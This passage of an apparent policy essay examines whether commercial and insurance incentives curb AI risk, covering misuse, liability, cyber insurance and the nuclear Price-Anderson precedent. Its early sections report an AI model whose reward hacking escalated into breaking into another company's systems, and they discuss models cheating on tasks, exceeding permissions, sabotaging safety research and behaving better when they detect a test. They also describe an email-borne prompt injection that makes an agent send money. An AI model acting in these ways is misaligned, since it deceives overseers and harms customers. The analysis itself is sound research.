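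On balance, the incident is good evidence that everyday and serious failures can share a cause, and evidence against the idea that commercial pressure will remove that cause in time. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. Some of the work the company has begun since then should also help customers. For example, it is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, as a bank would want an agent to do if it couldn't find a missing payment.

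### Misuse

The argument about shared causes applies mainly to misalignment, in which a system does something its developer and user didn't intend. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to hurt somebody. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a virus, a more obedient model is more dangerous. A developer could therefore make its model perfectly reliable for every customer without reducing the risk of misuse, and could even increase it.

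Safeguards against misuse mostly protect third parties and can reduce sales. A developer loses little by refusing to help make pathogens more deadly, but in cybersecurity it can hardly block attackers without also blocking some defenders. If a developer earns $2 billion a year from security work and its safeguards turn away 5% of legitimate business, it loses $100 million a year. The safeguards would pay for themselves only if the developer expected them to prevent at least that much in damages, fines or lost trust.

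Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made their larger models refuse too many harmless requests. Without this check, a developer could make a model look safe by having it refuse nearly everything, but customers would soon leave.

Some protections against misuse have a strong commercial case because the customer is the victim. For example, a criminal might hide an instruction in an email so that a company's AI agent reads it and sends him money. Businesses will pay for agents that ignore such instructions. The same skill could make a model better at noticing other requests it shouldn't obey, but when a user openly asks for help with a weapon, there is no hidden instruction to detect. The developer has to decide that the model should refuse, and its reasons for doing so come mostly from the law, its reputation and its staff's consciences.

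Misuse and misalignment can still make each other more dangerous. The ability to break into computer systems turned a cheating problem at OpenAI into an attack on another company, and a criminal would want the same ability. OpenAI warns that others may deliberately use comparable models to carry out attacks.

### What would show that safety work carries over

The most direct test would be to check whether a fix that developers made for commercial reasons also affects failures that nobody was trying to fix. Researchers could train 20 copies of the same model, give half of them the usual treatment for flattery and false claims of success, and then put all 20 through the same long reinforcement learning. The results would be strong evidence for the optimists if the treated copies were also much less likely to sabotage safety research or exceed their permissions, and for the pessimists if those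 copies only flattered people less.

The tests would have to include long tasks in which the model acts by itself, and situations that resemble its training, where Dubiński and colleagues found faults that ordinary questions missed. They would also have to be hard for the model to distinguish from real work. Developers could check this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with records of what it does for customers and inside the company. If it cheats in 0.1% of tests and 1% of real tasks, the tests aren't measuring how it behaves in real work.

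Records of real incidents could help answer the question without new experiments. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and trace the worst ones back to the training that produced them, preferably with independent researchers involved. If most of them came from a few ordinary faults such as reward hacking, and became rarer as developers fixed those faults, commercial safety work would deserve much more credit. If minor cheating became rarer but serious break-ins did not, that would suggest developers had fixed only what their customers could see.

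## Whether insurers can price and carry AI risk

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to look for faults that customers can't see. It could inspect how a model is trained, or charge more to a company whose agents keep cheating. Insurance may also help where lawsuits can't, because a company can pay a yearly premium to insure against a catastrophe whose damages it could never cover itself.

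### How a premium can make a company careful

Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. It could halve that chance by spending $50 million a year on safety, which would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. Without insurance, the start-up can lose only its $1 billion, so the spending would reduce its own expected loss by only $5 million a year, and it doesn't take the precaution.

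Now suppose the law requires the start-up to buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the start-up takes the precaution.

| Situation | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | $55 million |
| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer can see the precaution | $200 million | $150 million |
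| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer can't see it | $200 million | $250 million |

If an insurer can't see whether a start-up takes precautions, insurance gives the start-up less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for the whole loss. Economists call this moral hazard. According to the Institute for Law & AI, insurers respond by requiring safety standards, auditing customers, charging safer customers less and refusing some claims.

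An insurer that can't see what precautions the start-up takes still makes it pay $200 million a year to stay in business. If the product earns less than that, the start-up will stop selling it. Insurance priced this way can therefore reduce the amount of a dangerous activity, though it won't make the activity safer.

Insurance can encourage safety only if developers are liable for harm, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's proposals, points out. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If courts decide that a terrorist's misuse of a model relieves the developer of responsibility, cover for such misuse will cost almost nothing, and the insurer won't care whether the model's safeguards work.

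The start-up wouldn't choose to buy the $20 billion policy, because it would be paying $200 million a year to save its owners an expected $10 million. Companies do buy smaller policies, partly because large customers often insist on them. But a bank that wants its AI supplier to carry insurance is concerned about its own losses, so it is unlikely to ask for cover against an engineered pandemic.

Some of the best evidence that insurance can prevent accidents comes from underground fuel tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied an American state that stopped using a public fund to pay for leaks and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Leaks fell by more than 20%, because insurers charged more for old tanks and owners replaced them. An insurer can easily find out how old a tank is, but it would find it much harder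 to tell whether an AI model could behave dangerously in ways that tests don't reveal.

### The companies that want to sell it

Much of the case for relying on insurers comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for AI agents. In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), its founders, Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, propose combining insurance with safety standards and independent audits. An insurer has to estimate the risk fairly accurately, because it pays claims if its requirements are too weak and loses customers if they are too strict.

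In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia as a precedent, where fire insurance rewarded people for building safer houses. All three have a commercial interest. Kvist and Dattani are founders of AIUC, which sells both insurance and a safety standard for AI agents, and Cristian Trout was a consultant to the company at the time and has since joined it. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched with $15 million from investors. The founders also know the field well, since Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic and Dattani helped to run METR.

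Insurers have one advantage over auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises laws under which developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them, because a lenient certifier will attract more business. An insurer that is too lenient also attracts business, but it has to pay for the accidents it covers.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest version of the market-based case. It argues that companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Several contributors work for AIUC, insurers or insurance brokers, which would all profit from such a market. Others work at universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gabriel Weil is also a contributor.

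The risk from AI agents is hard to price because the length of task they can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. One proposal is for insurers to test each agent before insuring it, much as some pay people to try to hack a customer's network. But if a model detects the test and behaves better during it, the insurer would charge its developer too little.

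A single fault may also cause losses for many customers at once, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect to pay about $100 million a year. If a third of the customers use the same model and a fault in it causes each of them that loss, the insurer owes about $3.3 billion.

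For the most extreme risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, Trout and colleagues don't expect the ordinary market to be enough. They suggest an insurer owned by the developers, bonds that lose their value after a disaster, special liability rules and government support.

### What happened in cyber insurance

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand insurance against hacking. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them. The market grew, but law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the insurance did little to improve security.

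Research on cyber insurance has found that insurers mostly rely on long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data, even if it does so badly. Because insurers can't easily check, most set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry, so better security saves the customer little or nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problem with AI, where even developers disagree about which precautions work.

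Insurers can also reduce what they pay by helping customers avoid liability. Suppose a developer causes an average of $100 million of harm a year and its insurer pays for all of it. Better lawyers would halve the payments for $5 million, and better engineering would halve the harm for $30 million. The insurer hires the lawyers, after which the engineering would save it only another $25 million. That is less than the engineering costs, so the insurer doesn't fund it, although the public would be $20 million better off if it did.

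Something like this seems to have happened after cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with such attacks. Insurers often send a hacked customer to a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators so that their findings stay confidential. Some lawyers tell the investigators not to write a report, or to leave recommendations out of it, in case the victims' lawyers get hold of it. The company may then never fully learn how the hackers got in, and the insurer loses information it could have used to protect other customers.

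Cyber insurance has had some success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (asking for a code as well as a password) a normal precaution. But this was a well-understood defence that insurers could simply demand. Insurers seem better at spreading known precautions than at finding new ones, and developers still need new ones for the worst AI risks.

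Strict liability would make lawyers less useful, since a company couldn't avoid paying by showing that it had been careful. It may also make insurers more interested in research on precautions. Under negligence, courts compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer not to fund a better precaution. Once some developers adopted it, the others would look careless, and the insurer would have to pay the claims against them.

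### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers sell cover for disasters with little or no history, with mixed results. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or sharply raised their prices. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns.

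Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes from such cases that insurers handle a danger reasonably well if they have foreseen it, even if they can't measure it accurately, but badly if they haven't. Governments didn't foresee the attacks or the lockdowns either.

To anticipate more dangers, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Dark Speculation* that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate team of underwriters estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In 2024, it asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb spreading radioactive caesium, and specified the street corner in Atlanta and the wind direction.

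The method should help with catastrophes that people can describe, such as a stolen model that shuts down a power grid. It also requires people with vague fears to specify what would have to happen, which may lower some estimates. But nobody can check the probabilities against experience, so even a careful scenario could produce a badly wrong estimate.

### What insurers will cover now

Many businesses probably have some insurance against AI accidents even though their policies don't mention AI, because courts usually interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude harm from generative AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, state regulators have reportedly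 approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage caused by AI.

Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, has offered up to $25 million of cover, and AIUC up to $50 million. These sums could easily cover the losses from a chatbot that quotes the wrong prices, but they would hardly matter to a frontier developer.

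The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic paid authors for copying their books. OpenAI had also discussed setting aside investors' money to pay claims. That would help victims, but unlike insurance, it wouldn't give an outsider a reason to check OpenAI's work.

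A year later, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident might exceed what any insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and that American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital. A $5 trillion catastrophe would cost more than four times that amount.

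### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout's "When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?" explains when insurance should prevent more harm than it causes through moral hazard. Companies must already be too careless, or an insurer has nothing to correct. The insurer must also find it worthwhile to prevent accidents rather than just pay for them. Trout expects this when the insurer has a few very large customers, specialises in their industry and faces little competition. Otherwise, rival insurers would benefit from its safety research without paying for it.

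He then asks whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most anyone can insure. He finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and that many of the start-ups probably couldn't. To his surprise, he concludes that limited assets aren't the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He worries more about the race for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that each company hopes a rival will pay for.

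His figures are already out of date. He valued Anthropic at $60 billion, but it was worth about 25 times as much at its share sale. For harms of $20 billion, this strengthens his conclusion about limited assets.

Trout recommends requiring insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the insurer couldn't exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Developers couldn't use an insurer they own, since they would still bear their own losses. He thinks a broader law requiring $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accident would achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention over many small risks.

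Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the maximum payment. He expects few offers above $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, he would threaten to make the insurance industry set up a more expensive joint insurer. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have good reason to share safety research and watch careless members.

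A $2 billion policy priced at 10% of its limit would cost $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of Anthropic's recent revenue. But the policy would hardly change the company's incentives directly, because Anthropic can already afford to lose $2 billion, and the insurer would pay for the loss. Any gain in safety would have to come from the insurer's inspections, safety research and power to withhold cover.

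Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that would cost more than their assets. Compulsory insurance restores that incentive only if the harm is still small enough to insure, as it is for the start-up with a $20 billion risk. It doesn't do so for a developer worth more than $1 trillion, because any harm too large for the company to pay for is also far too large for its insurers. Trout's mandate therefore mainly targets the companies for which this particular benefit is smallest, though he suggests scaling the required cover if a legislature includes smaller ones.

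### A government fee instead of insurance

If insurers can't cover the largest risks, the government could charge developers for them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay a fee before each large training run, in return for a government promise to cover disasters. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $1 billion.

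A government agency would estimate the damage, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would supply the probability. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn a reward if their answer was more common than the group had predicted. For instance, if respondents predict on average that 10% will choose "1 in 1,000" and 20% do, everyone who chose it gets a reward. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so in theory each person's best strategy is to answer truthfully, provided most others do too.

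Developers would still want to make their own models look safe, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's answers when setting its fee and surveying mostly independent experts. The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that many developers support.

He prefers a fee to Weil's punitive damages, which he thinks courts would set erratically and the Constitution might not allow. Faced with punitive damages, a developer might also choose to spend money on good lawyers rather than safety research. A fee avoids these problems because the company pays a known amount whether or not anything goes wrong, and can't escape part of it by going bankrupt.

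The method gets people to report what they believe, but their beliefs may be wrong. If the experts settled on 1 in 100,000 when the truth was 1 in 1,000, the developer would pay $100 million instead of $10 billion. The fee would also need to fall when a company made its model safer. Trout recommends basing it partly on the computing power used for training. If computing power were the only factor, a developer would have to train a smaller model to lower the fee. Trout criticizes the government's former fees for nuclear plants on the same grounds, because they depended only on how much power a plant could produce.

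### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American power companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell them enough, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. A pool of insurers provided $60 million of cover for each plant, the government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry.

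| Part of the damage | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all American reactors, after an accident at any one of them | Up to about $166 million for each reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total |
| The rest | Whoever Congress decides should pay | Not fixed in advance |

The second layer makes all owners share the cost of any one owner's mistakes. Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would share the damages that the responsible company couldn't pay.

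Supporters of AI insurance can point to good evidence that nuclear insurers take safety seriously. The nuclear insurers' pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings agree fairly well with those of government inspectors. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a leading government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Later experience showed the insurers were closer. This may have been partly luck, because insurers usually charge extra when they are unsure, which raises the risk implied by their premiums.

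After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plant owners also set up an institute that inspects their plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on it *Hostages of Each Other*, because one more accident could have ruined them all. But the government was tightening its own safety rules at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement in safety came from insurance. The insurers paid about $71 million for Three Mile Island, well within the first layer of coverage, and no accident has ever drawn on the second.

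Critics regard the limit on liability as a subsidy. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 million a year, but with a limit of $16 billion the industry expects to pay only $160,000 of it. If the accident is ten times as likely, the subsidy is ten times as large, which is one reason published estimates differ so much. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules adopted in 1988. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

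The limit probably does less to make reactor owners careless than these figures suggest, because a meltdown also destroys a very expensive reactor. Harm caused by an AI model would not destroy the model, so its developer could keep selling it unless regulators or customers objected.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar system for AI catastrophes that private insurers can't cover. If Congress also copied the liability limit, the limit could remove more of the incentive to be careful than the insurance added. A developer worth $1.5 trillion would lose everything if it had to pay for a $5 trillion catastrophe. With a $16 billion limit, it would owe at most about 1% of its value.
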